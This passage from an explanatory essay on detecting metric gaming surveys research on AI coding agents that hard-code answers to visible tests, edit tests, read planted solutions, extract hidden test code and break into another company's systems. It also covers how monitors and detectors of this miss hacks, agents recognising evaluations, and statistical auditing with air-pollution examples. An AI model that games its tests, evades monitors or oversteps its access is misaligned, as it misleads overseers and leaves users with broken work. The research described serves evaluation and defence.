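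Each agent worked inside a search program that requests many versions and selects which one to develop further. Zhao and colleagues compared three strategies: branching from the most promising version, revising a single version step by step, and revising step by step while keeping the highest scorer. None was reliably the safest. With Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the gap was roughly 43 to 48 points under all three. Branching gave the best held-out score with OpenAI's Codex but the largest gap with the open-source OpenCode. Longer searches did not remove the gap, and among the worst runs they often widened it.

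In one run, a search discarded the better of two programs. The task was to write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions that a machine can run. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. The search instead chose a version that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers, which passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. As in the earlier toy example, strict selection on the metric picked the version whose score had the largest error.

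### Whether the gap measures gaming

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking. Several of their own results suggest that much of it is plain inability.

Weaker models had about the same visible scores as stronger ones but much lower held-out scores, so their gaps were larger. We would expect the same pattern from an honest programmer who is not very good, because combining features is harder than building them one at a time. Suppose every feature works by itself, and any two features work together 80 per cent of the time. A test that combines three features depends on three pairs, so if the pairs fail independently, the program passes 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent, of the held-out tests. That produces a 49-point gap without any gaming. Inability could also explain why the gap grows with size, since 10 features make 45 pairs and 20 features make 190.

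The researchers read a selection of the programs and found few deliberate exploits. In the most common failure, features worked separately but not together, which the researchers say is not deliberate hacking.

They also tried showing the agents some combined tests. This should close the gap between the visible and held-out scores if an agent could do the work but had no reason to. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task it grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed, which suggests these tasks were too hard for the agents. Even on the database task, the smaller gap doesn't by itself show that the programs improved, because harder visible tests can shrink the gap by lowering the visible score. The held-out score is a better measure of improvement.

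An evaluator could separate the two explanations with a third set of tests, hidden from the agent, that check one feature each on new inputs:

| Kind of program | Visible tests, one feature | Hidden tests, one feature | Hidden tests, combined features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns stored answers | High | Low | Low |
| Has features that don't work together | High | High | Low |
| Sound | High | High | High |

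Users get a poor program in the first two rows, but sealing the tests helps only in the first. The second needs a more capable agent or a smaller task.

### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. If the instructions imply that the right answer is 2, for example, the altered test accepts only 3. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and report the problem if a test was wrong. An agent that merely lacks skill fails, and an agent can pass only by breaking these instructions. The pass rate therefore measures how often agents cheat, and the best possible score is zero.

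A language model altered the tests. For the 349 tasks taken from SWE-bench Verified, the researchers discarded any altered test that passed with either the original correct solution or the unmodified code. They added 103 shorter puzzles from LiveCodeBench. Every task had a "one-off" version, with one wrong expected answer, and a "conflicting" version, with tests that contradict each other.

GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 per cent of the one-off puzzles. More capable models generally cheated more, although two newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The working conditions mattered as much as the model:

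| Change in conditions (conflicting versions) | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest instead of loose instructions, GPT-5, puzzles | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instead of looser instructions, GPT-5, SWE-bench tasks | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human, GPT-5, SWE-bench tasks | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human, o3, SWE-bench tasks | 49% | 12% |
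| Several attempts with feedback instead of one, average of all models, SWE-bench tasks | 33% | 38% |

Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing, but the agents then solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them was a reasonable compromise. It restored their performance on those tasks and stopped the Claude models' most common trick, editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, including code tailored to the particular test, and read-only access doesn't prevent those.

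A later experiment also served as a check on the benchmark. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in programming environments that reward hacking. Its cheating rate on the impossible puzzles rose from 3 to 38 per cent, so the benchmark detected a defect that the researchers had in effect seeded. Before this training, they had taught some copies of the model a set of written rules, including never to game an evaluation, but those copies still learned to hack.

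Cheating rates on impossible tasks are harder to apply to ordinary work, because difficulty may affect cheating differently in the two settings. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible tasks adapted from easy originals. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which plants checkable shortcuts in solvable games such as Wordle, the hacking rate rose with difficulty for most models. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of eight models on twenty programming tasks, also found that more models tended to attempt cheating on harder tasks. Difficulty determines whether an agent needs a shortcut when a task has an honest solution, whereas on an impossible task, an easy original may let the agent reach the contradiction sooner. Evaluators who want to predict cheating on ordinary work should therefore test agents on solvable tasks.

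### Current agents on tasks that look possible

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection to impossible tasks. An agent that finds an obviously broken test may decide that its job is to repair the test, and may openly say that it did. Whether that counts as cheating is debatable, even if the instructions forbid changing the test.

Their own tasks look solvable, make it clear that the user expects honest work, and leave a clue to forbidden help lying around. In one, the agent has to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, and the image file mentions another file that holds the coordinates. Noticing the clue doesn't count as cheating, but trying to read the coordinates does. The overall score is the average over ten kinds of work, one of which measures flattery of the user's opinions instead of a forbidden act. These are the results for agents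 that were current in September 2026:

| Agent | Overall | Mathematical research | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 82% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 75% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 95% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 52% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 98% | 5% |
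| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 15% |

An evaluator who tested only software engineering would have rated GPT-6 Sol as honest as Claude Opus 5.5. Even the best agent overall used the planted proof in most of its mathematical tasks. How often an agent takes shortcuts also depends heavily on which ones the tester planted. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which covers somewhat older models, found rates of only 0 to 13.9 per cent.

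How often a model cheats also depends on its instructions and its *harness*, the software that gives it tools and passes messages back and forth. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 from its maker's harness to a general one, its average cheating rate, excluding the flattery tasks, rose from 42 to 97 per cent. In a chess task, changing one sentence of the instructions sharply reduced cheating. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a similar reminder often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it, and one such reminder made Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat more.

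A cheating rate depends on the model, the harness and the instructions. To find out whether a new model cheats more than the old one, an evaluator has to test both with the same harness and instructions, and these have to be the ones the organisation uses in practice.

### Monitors that read the agent's actions

Planted shortcuts can reveal only the kinds of cheating the tester thought of, and only during the test. A *monitor* reads the log of any job, including real work, and flags suspicious behaviour. Like any other check, it has a sensitivity and a false alarm rate.

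Logs from impossible tasks are useful for measuring a monitor's sensitivity, because every pass is a known case of cheating. Zhong and colleagues used language models as monitors to read such logs. The monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on the short puzzles but only 42 to 65 per cent on the larger SWE-bench tasks. Some agents gave plausible excuses. One claimed to be keeping the program compatible with older versions, and the monitor accepted this although the task was to remove the old behaviour.

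Reading every log with a large language model is also expensive. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small detector on a laptop in 15 hours and compared it with a large-model judge, GPT-5.4, on logs of agents doing command-line tasks. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent allowed for each, the detector caught 83 per cent of the hacks and the judge caught 71 per cent. Those two tests used different negative cases; when the negative cases were the same, the detector caught 91 per cent. The researchers roughly estimate, but did not measure, that processing 10,000 logs costs about $100 with the judge and one cent with the detector.

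At these rates, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common hacking is. Suppose the detector reads 1,000 logs. If 200 of them contain hacks, it catches 166 and raises 40 false alarms, so four out of five alarms are correct. If only 10 contain hacks, it catches 8 and raises about 50 false alarms, so an investigator who follows up every alarm will waste time on six out of seven.

The detector also relies mostly on what the agents wrote about their reasoning. With that text removed, it caught 8.5 per cent of hacks, and a version trained only on actions and their results caught 23 per cent. Large-model judges caught 44 per cent without the text. When another model reworded the reasoning in 30 logs that the detector had caught, the detector missed 7 of them. In an artificial test, changing a single token moved its verdict from clean to strongly suspicious.

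The hacks may also have been unusually easy to spot. The collection's builders had told the agents to hack, and another model had then tried to erase the signs of this from the logs. Belenky and colleagues discarded a third of those logs because the agents still mentioned being told to hack. They don't know how well the detector would work on agents other than the three in the collection or, presumably, on agents that hack without being told to.

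Action logs can also make legitimate work look like cheating. *Coding or Cheating?* counted inspecting certain files as a sign of hacking, but every model did this on one task because they had to inspect those files to repair a fault in how the program was built. *Hodoscope* (2026) can help evaluators get started when they don't yet know which signs to look for. It groups similar actions and shows which groups are common in one set of logs and rare in another. On GPT-5's logs from ordinary and impossible tasks, it brought up several of the known forms of cheating without labelled examples.

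### Training against a monitor

A developer can go further and penalise an agent during training whenever the monitor flags it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, describes a monitor that reads an agent's commands, network use and file changes, looking for actions such as searching for the published solution. Reviewers, themselves AI agents, kept examining new logs and adding tricks to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three sets of programming tasks, with the total added here:

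| Share of all runs | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without being flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed and flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

If the flags are right, the share of honest passes rose by 20 points with the monitor, even though the overall pass rate fell by nearly 8 points. A manager who saw only the pass rate would have concluded that the monitor had made the model worse.

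It is hard to tell whether they are right, because the same monitor set the penalty and did the counting. An agent that learned a trick missing from the monitor's list would appear in the first row of the table. Khursheed and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against a monitor of a model's reasoning taught the model to hide its intent. The Qwen monitor checks actions, which are harder to disguise than reasoning, but an agent can still replace a listed action with an unlisted one. The obvious probe is to have experts who didn't help write the list judge a sample of unflagged passes from both versions blind.

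The Qwen team's figures also show that agents that misbehave don't always pass more often. In an earlier set of training runs, agents passed 60 per cent of the time overall. They passed 72 per cent of the time when they looked up a published solution, but only 41 per cent when they tampered with the scoring software. The team credits its hardened test environment with making tampering less rewarding. Agents may also have tampered mainly when they were already stuck, so the figure doesn't show that tampering lowered their chances.

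### One model with three time horizons

Cheating also makes an agent's ability hard to measure, as METR (2026) found in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives an agent software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It calls this length the agent's *time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent can run for ten hours.

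GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
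| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

To see why the spread is so large, suppose an agent makes ten attempts at long tasks. Three succeed honestly, four pass by cheating and three fail. Its success rate is 30 per cent if the cheating runs count as failures, 70 per cent if they count as successes, and 50 per cent (three in six) if they are left out. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 per cent, so the rule for counting cheating runs can change it a lot.

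The first rule assumes that the agent could not have done any of those tasks honestly, and the last assumes that it could have done them all, so its real ability probably lies between the two resulting scores. Leaving the runs out also assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats on tasks it finds difficult. It left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

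METR refused to call any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

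Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would narrow the range more than any scoring rule could. It would also protect the held-out tests, which stay held out only as long as the agent can't reach them. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about tests that METR had hidden, and in another it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Phan and colleagues describe a further-reaching incident in 2026, in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, with reward gaming as a contributing factor.

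### Agents that recognise a test

All these probes assume that an agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use *evaluation awareness*. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of 413 logs from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given one random log of each kind, the models would rank the evaluation log as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

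Recognising a test can bias the result either way. An agent may behave better because it infers that it is being watched, or worse because it infers that nothing real is at stake. It may also hold back to seem less capable than it is. Suppose an agent cheats on 30 per cent of real jobs and of tests it doesn't recognise, but on only 10 per cent of tests it does recognise. If it recognises 60 per cent of tests, the evaluator will measure a cheating rate of 18 per cent. If its successor recognises 90 per cent and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 12 per cent. The developer then reports an improvement, although the new agent still cheats on 30 per cent of real jobs.

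An agent's remarks about being tested are a poor guide to whether it has noticed the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute. When testers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of evaluations and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. But the share in which the model mentioned the test unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. An evaluator who searched the logs for such remarks would have concluded that awareness was declining. Frequent remarks are still a warning. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model said so often that it suspected a test that the results would have been unreliable.

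The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers. When the researchers began each prompt with a note saying it was part of an evaluation, the bias fell greatly in almost every model they tested. Yet in CheatBench, agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated no less often than those that didn't. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

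These findings conflict less than they seem to. The note in *Value Leakage* was an experiment, so it shows that a plain announcement changes behaviour. But a model may treat an announcement as a hint to be careful, which is different from working out for itself that it is in a test. The CheatBench comparison is only a correlation. Agents may voice suspicion mostly when the bait is obvious and the honest work has failed, which is also when they are most likely to cheat. That overlap could hide a real effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which tested 37 open models, argues that a safety claim based on a benchmark can mislead unless it specifies which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

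An evaluator can measure the bias in a particular agent with a randomised comparison. A random half of the tasks keep the usual signs of a test, such as tidy folders and invented company names, while the other half include the clutter of real work. A difference in cheating rates between the halves shows that these signs affect the agent's behaviour. If there is no difference, the agent may be ignoring the signs or recognising both versions as tests. Asking it afterwards which tasks were tests would help distinguish these explanations. The nearest equivalent of the forensic laboratory's blind test is to audit a random sample of logs from real jobs after the work is done. This removes the risk that the agent will recognise a test, but leaves the auditor without a planted answer to check against.

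## Telling gaming from chance, from honest trade-offs and from a spoiled probe

Any of these probes can flag a real gain or miss a false one. As with the reward-hacking detector, the chance that a flag is correct depends partly on how common false gains are.

### How much one flag proves

Suppose an organisation reports 1,000 gains, 100 of them false, and an evaluator runs a probe on each. The probe flags 80 per cent of the false gains and 5 per cent of the real ones.

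| | False gains | Real gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Passed | 20 | 855 | 875 |

Of the 125 flagged gains, 80 are false, so a flag means a 64 per cent chance of a false gain. That may seem low for a probe that is wrong about only one real gain in twenty, but there are nine times as many real gains as false ones. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in the form of odds:

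odds after a flag = odds before × (share of false gains flagged ÷ share of real gains flagged)

The odds before a flag are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16, so the odds after a flag are 16 to 9. A second, independent flag multiplies the odds by 16 again, giving 256 to 9, or a probability of about 97 per cent.

Independent probes are hard to get. If both probes use the same arrival log, a mistake in the log can set off both. Suppose that, for this reason, the second probe also flags half of the 45 real gains that the first wrongly flagged, and that it flags 64 of the 80 false gains the first caught. A gain with two flags then has a 74 per cent chance of being false, which is not much higher than the chance for a gain with one flag.

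The 10 per cent starting figure is usually the least certain input. If only 1 per cent of gains are false, a flagged gain has a 14 per cent chance of being false, and if half are, it has a 94 per cent chance. Thorough audits of past gains give a rough starting figure, and the evaluator should show the result for several starting figures. The false alarm rate is easier to measure. The evaluator can split one month's repairs at random into two halves, run the probe as if they came from different periods, and repeat this many times. Whether 64 per cent is enough to act on depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

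### Running twelve probes at once

If an evaluator runs 12 independent probes on a real gain, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46 per cent (1 − 0.95¹²). Reporting only the probe that raised the alarm could make the gain look like gaming, so the evaluator should always state how many probes they ran.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of probes, so each of the 12 has a false alarm rate of about 0.4 per cent. The stricter threshold also makes each probe miss more real falls. An audit of 880 cases per period would detect a fall from 92 to 88 per cent only 47 per cent of the time, instead of 80 per cent. Getting back to 80 per cent would take about 1,540 cases per period.

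Burnat and Davidson (2026) found in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* that the same correction delays detection. They simulated an organisation that reports a figure in each of 12 rounds and an auditor who checks some of those rounds. When the organisation reported honestly but with noise, the correction kept the chance of any false alarm at or below 6.5 per cent. But when the organisation chose the most flattering of five estimates each round and the auditor checked every third round, the correction raised the average time to detection from 2.7 to 4.2 rounds.

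Repeating the probe on new cases is often better. If a flag counts only when the probe also flags a fresh sample, the chance of a false alarm across all 12 probes drops from 46 to 3 per cent. The chance of catching a false gain falls from 80 to 64 per cent, a smaller loss than under the correction. Only the flagged probes need a second sample.

### When a clean result means little

In the table of 1,000 gains, a pass lowers the chance that a gain is false from 10 to 2.3 per cent, provided the probe catches 80 per cent of false gains. The audit of 220 cases would catch a fall from 92 to 88 per cent only 29 per cent of the time. If all 100 false gains hid falls of that size, 71 would pass the audit, and a pass would lower the chance only to 7.7 per cent.

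Finding no faults can also mislead. An auditor who finds no bad repairs in a sample of 20 can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 14 per cent. If the auditor finds none in a sample of 300, the limit falls to 1 per cent.

An organisation that chooses how much evidence to supply can exploit this. In one of Burnat and Davidson's simulations, the organisation overstated its result by 5 points and based its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000. For a rate near 50 per cent, the smaller sample widens the auditor's margin for chance from 3.1 to 9.8 points, and the overstatement passed every ordinary audit. A rule that flagged any report with fewer than 500 cases caught it at the first audit, but would also flag an honest organisation with few customers. It is safer for the evaluator to choose the sample, and to report the smallest fall the probe would probably have caught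 alongside every clean result.

### Record scores fall back without gaming

A branch with a record score has probably had some luck, so its next score will probably be lower. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

The evaluator can calculate how big a fall to expect:

expected next score = average + r × (latest score − average)

where r is the correlation between branches' scores in two ordinary months. Suppose a firm has 40 branches with an average success rate of 80 per cent. Their true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, and luck adds a standard deviation of 4 points each month, about what one would expect with 100 tickets per branch. Then r is 9 ÷ (9 + 16), or 0.36. A branch that scores 90 per cent should expect 83.6 per cent next month, and anything from about 74 to 93 would be unsurprising. A fall to 78 is no evidence of gaming.

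The effect can also make a probe look useful when it isn't. If the manager sends auditors to a branch that scored 70 per cent, the branch's expected score next month is 76.4 per cent even if the auditors achieve nothing.

Regression to the mean affects branches picked for their scores. Across all 40 branches, luck largely cancels out, so if their average audited score has fallen, the evaluator needs another explanation.

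### Changes in the cases that arrive

The incoming work may have become harder. If the repair service went from receiving 600 easy and 400 hard tickets to receiving 500 of each, its original success rate of 74 per cent would drop to 70 per cent even if everyone worked as before.

Comparing tickets of equal difficulty would reveal this. Manheim cites an analysis of school results in which some diverse areas did worse than others overall but better for every group of pupils. The arrival log also helps separate a real shift, which changes the mix of tickets that arrive, from task avoidance, which changes the mix that the service attempts. The distinction isn't perfect, because customers with difficult faults may stop calling a service known for turning them away.

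### Looking where nobody has a reason to cheat

An evaluator can check whether a suspicious pattern disappears when the incentive does, even without being able to list every innocent explanation. Zou (2021) did this with American air quality in *Unwatched Pollution*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses ground monitors to judge whether counties meet its limits on particulate pollution, such as soot. Many monitors ran only one day in six, on a calendar the EPA published in advance. Zou used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to measure the air on the other days too.

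Near these monitors, particulate pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days. Weather and traffic are unlikely explanations, since neither follows a six-day cycle. The gap disappeared after a monitor was retired, and there was none around monitors that ran every day. It exceeded 7 per cent when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit, and was almost zero when the same county's air had recently been good.

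The pattern seems to come from brief cutbacks on monitored days, not from moving pollution to unmonitored days. Local governments may have helped to coordinate these cutbacks. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10 per cent more likely on monitored days to issue a warning asking residents to pollute less.

### Gaming or an honest trade-off

Sometimes the loss is real, but the owner of the goal, the person or body entitled to say what the system is for, would accept it for the sake of the gain. If the repair service's owner had agreed to turn away 300 hard tickets to halve the hours, that would be a trade-off. It would look much more like gaming if the manager made the same change and reported only that success had risen to 93 per cent. The tickets, hours and repairs are identical in the two cases, so the evaluator needs other evidence to tell them apart.

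Disclosure is the easiest thing to check. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which the party being evaluated knows of a possible measure and decides whether to reveal it. The party prefers to reveal measures that identify the hardest tasks and conceal those that identify the easiest. A repair service that often mentions its difficult tickets but never its trivial ones would fit this pattern. In the model, the party can also do best by adding noise to the measure it reveals, so a vague statement that "the mix of work varied" is weak evidence of openness. Silence doesn't prove gaming, because a manager may not have noticed the loss.

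The evaluator should then find out whether the owner would still call the change a gain after seeing all its effects. An owner who has already announced a success has a reason to say yes, so it helps to describe the service before and after the change without saying which is which. Suppose each version receives the same 1,000 requests, but the old one repairs 740 appliances in 1,000 hours and the new one repairs 578 in 500 hours. If the owner prefers the old one without knowing which it is, the change was not a gain by the owner's own standard.

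It also matters who bears the loss. To judge a metric's fairness, Manheim asks, among other things, whether the behaviour it encourages causes losses elsewhere. The government that set the four-hour target for English hospitals paid for the extra admissions itself, and patients appear to have benefited, so it could reasonably have accepted that cost. With air monitoring, a factory and a city government might both be content with clean readings on monitored days, but the residents who breathe the air on other days have not agreed to this. The evaluator should report such a loss even if the owner approves of it.

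### Probes become targets too

A probe that affects someone's pay or legal status gives them a reason to prepare for it. The air monitors were a check on pollution, and polluters could see from the public calendar when the check would happen.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that fine-particle pollution was about 9 per cent higher when monitors that run one day in three were offline, and about 4 per cent higher when daily monitors were offline. The sampling schedule can't explain the second figure, because those monitors are supposed to run every day. The inspectors warn that local agencies could switch monitors off when they expect bad air. But equipment that breaks down more often in smoke or heat could produce the same gap, and the inspectors say their results do not indicate malicious behaviour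 at any specific site. Of the sites with worse air when offline, 18 per cent would go from meeting the air standards to missing them if the gap were taken into account.

The inspectors recommended restricting who receives the calendar, and the EPA agreed. But state and local agencies will still receive it, and their governments face penalties when the air is too dirty. Their second recommendation, to screen sites regularly using other pollution measurements, is probably the stronger safeguard because it doesn't depend on keeping the calendar secret.

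### What secrecy, random timing and rotation cost

Manheim compares several ways to make a metric harder to game, and most of them also work for probes. The costs in this table largely follow his, adapted to probes:

| Method | Fairness | Predictability | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the measure secret | Anyone who finds it out has an advantage | People who don't understand the goal have nothing to aim for | People may suspect what they can't see |
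| Check at random times | Chance affects who gets caught | Staff can't plan for a visit | Some may suspect that the draw was rigged |
| Change the test regularly | One version may be harder than another | Results are harder to compare over time | Low cost if everyone expects the changes |
| Use several measures | Each may suit some people better than others | People may not know which to put first | A complicated score is hard to verify |
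| Choose the measure afterwards | The person choosing can favour someone | Feedback comes late | The choice can look corrupt, or be corrupt |

A secret measure becomes less secret as people work out what earns rewards, so Manheim suggests using it once and then changing it, as schools do with exam papers. Even then, people who know the usual types of question have an advantage. Adding more measures helps little if the same trick works on all of them.

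According to Zou, the EPA chose a fixed monitoring calendar partly to avoid the administrative costs of a random one. Daily monitoring would remove the problem of timing, but according to EPA figures from 1993, it would cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring one day in six.

Choosing the measure afterwards is the hardest method to reconcile with a Goodhart probe, which must be specified before anyone knows its result. Manheim would have an uninvolved third party make the choice, and would limit it to dropping or reweighting measures from a list fixed in advance. An evaluator can go further by giving an outsider a sealed, dated plan and opening it after the period ends. This prevents staff from preparing for the probe and the evaluator from adjusting it to suit the result.

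### Publish the method and hide the cases

A good compromise is to publish what the probe measures, how the evaluator selects cases and what counts as a failure, while keeping the specific cases and dates secret. Staff then know what good work is and can object to an unfair rule, but they can't limit their good work to the cases the probe will check.

Burnat and Davidson simulated audits to test whether it matters if an organisation knows which rounds will be checked. The auditor checked four of the 12 rounds, drawn at random. When the organisation knew which four, it overstated its results by 5 points in the other eight, and the auditor never caught it. When it knew the method but not which rounds would be checked, the auditor caught it in all 30 simulated runs, whether it overstated every round or guessed which rounds to report honestly. The organisation followed fixed rules and had no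 incentives to weigh, so the simulation doesn't show what a cleverer cheat would do.

Such a cheat might overstate only occasionally. If four months out of 12 are checked at random, and a check always catches an overstatement made in that month, a cheat who overstates in one month has a 33 per cent chance of being caught. The chance rises to 75 per cent for three months and 97 per cent for six. Random checks therefore limit how much cheating is worthwhile, but they don't end it.

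Publishing the method also reveals what it can't detect, which is a reason to change the test from time to time. After each round, the evaluator can release the cases so that anyone accused can dispute the finding. Released cases can't be reused, so the budget has to cover new ones.

### What to test after each result

| Result | Innocent explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| One probe out of many raises a flag | Chance | Repeat that probe on new cases |
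| A record score falls back | Luck in the record month | Compare the fall with the expected one, and check the average of all branches |
| The audited success rate falls | Harder cases arrived | Compare cases of equal difficulty, or use a comparison group |
| Results are better when someone is checking | A natural cycle, or equipment that fails in bad conditions | Look for the same pattern where nobody gains from it |
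| The metric rises and another result gets worse | A trade-off that the owner accepts | Check what the manager disclosed, show the owner both sets of figures and find out who bears the loss |
| The probe finds nothing | The gain is real | Work out the smallest fall it could have caught, then repeat it with cases the system could not have known about |

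## Making the finding change a decision

A probe can detect a falling result and still not change any decision. By the time the finding is available, a manager may have announced the metric's gain or hired people because of it, and someone can usually find a reason to discount bad news. People can agree much more easily on how to use a finding before they know what it is.

### What to agree before the probe runs

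The people involved first have to name a decision that is still open. For the repair service, it might be whether to extend the new process to the firm's other branches. If the firm has already extended it and would never go back, the probe can't change the decision, and the money is better spent elsewhere.

They then agree on the numerical result that would change the decision. If they only agree to "stop if quality suffers," people can argue later about what counts as suffering. They also name one person who can stop the change, because the evaluator rarely has that authority and a committee can put off deciding. That person needs a deadline, because the change continues during any delay.

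Finally, they decide who may overrule the result. No rule can foresee everything, and a flood in the month of the audit might make the figures meaningless. But anyone who overrules the result should have to give written reasons, so that others can check later whether those reasons held up. A rule for the repair service might read:

> The firm will decide on 1 October whether to extend the new repair process to its other branches. By 15 September, an independent engineer will audit 200 randomly chosen requests from before the change and 200 from after it. Requests that the service never attempted will count as not fixed. If the later sample contains at least 18 fewer working appliances than the earlier one, or if the engineer has not finished all 400 audits, the head of operations will stop the extension by 22 September. Only the managing director may overrule this, in writing and within five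 working days, and the reasons will go to the board with the engineer's findings.

If the new process makes no difference to the share of requests fixed, chance will trigger this rule about 2 per cent of the time. A fall from 74.0 to 57.8 per cent, as in the worked example, will trigger it about 94 per cent of the time. Without the clause about unfinished audits, a manager who expects bad news could delay the engineer until the extension had gone ahead.

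### How likely a false gain has to be

Acting on a flag doesn't require certainty, or even a better than even chance, that the gain is false. It depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the chance that the gain is false, C1 the cost of reversing a real gain, and C2 the cost of keeping a false one. Reversing is a mistake only if the gain is real, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Keeping is a mistake only if the gain is false, so its expected cost is p × C2. Reversing is therefore cheaper when

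p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Suppose that reversing a real gain would cost the firm £40,000 and keeping a false one would cost £200,000. The threshold is 40,000 ÷ 240,000, or about 17 per cent. The flagged gain with a 64 per cent chance of being false is far above it:

| Chance that the gain is false | Expected cost of reversing | Expected cost of keeping | Cheaper choice |
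|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | £34,400 | £28,000 | Keep |
| 17% | £33,300 | £33,300 | Equal |
| 64% | £14,400 | £128,000 | Reverse |

If the two costs were swapped, the threshold would be 83 per cent, and the firm should keep the gain even at 64 per cent.

The limit of 18 appliances in the specimen rule fits the original costs. Suppose the firm initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the process has lowered the share of requests fixed from 74.0 to 57.8 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance that the share hasn't changed, in which case the saving in hours is real. If the audit finds 17 fewer working appliances, the chance of a false gain rises to about 15 per cent, which is still below the threshold. If it finds 18 fewer, the chance rises to about 21 per cent, which is above it.

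C2 depends on how long the mistake would last. If a false gain costs £20,000 a month and the next review is ten months away, C2 is £200,000. If the firm reviews the decision every month, C2 falls to £20,000 and the threshold rises to 67 per cent. A firm that can easily revise the decision later can therefore wait for stronger evidence. Both costs should also include harm to people outside the firm, such as customers whose appliances stay broken. Otherwise, the formula will favour keeping gains whose harm falls outside the firm.

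A third choice is to collect more evidence before deciding. At the 17 per cent threshold, keeping the change and reversing it each have an expected cost of about £33,300, so an audit that settled the question beyond doubt would be worth up to that amount. At 64 per cent it would be worth at most £14,400, because the firm should probably reverse the change anyway. The formula needs only rough costs, but people should write them down before the probe runs, because estimates of the cost of reversing tend to grow once somebody wants to keep the gain.

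### Guardrail metrics at Spotify

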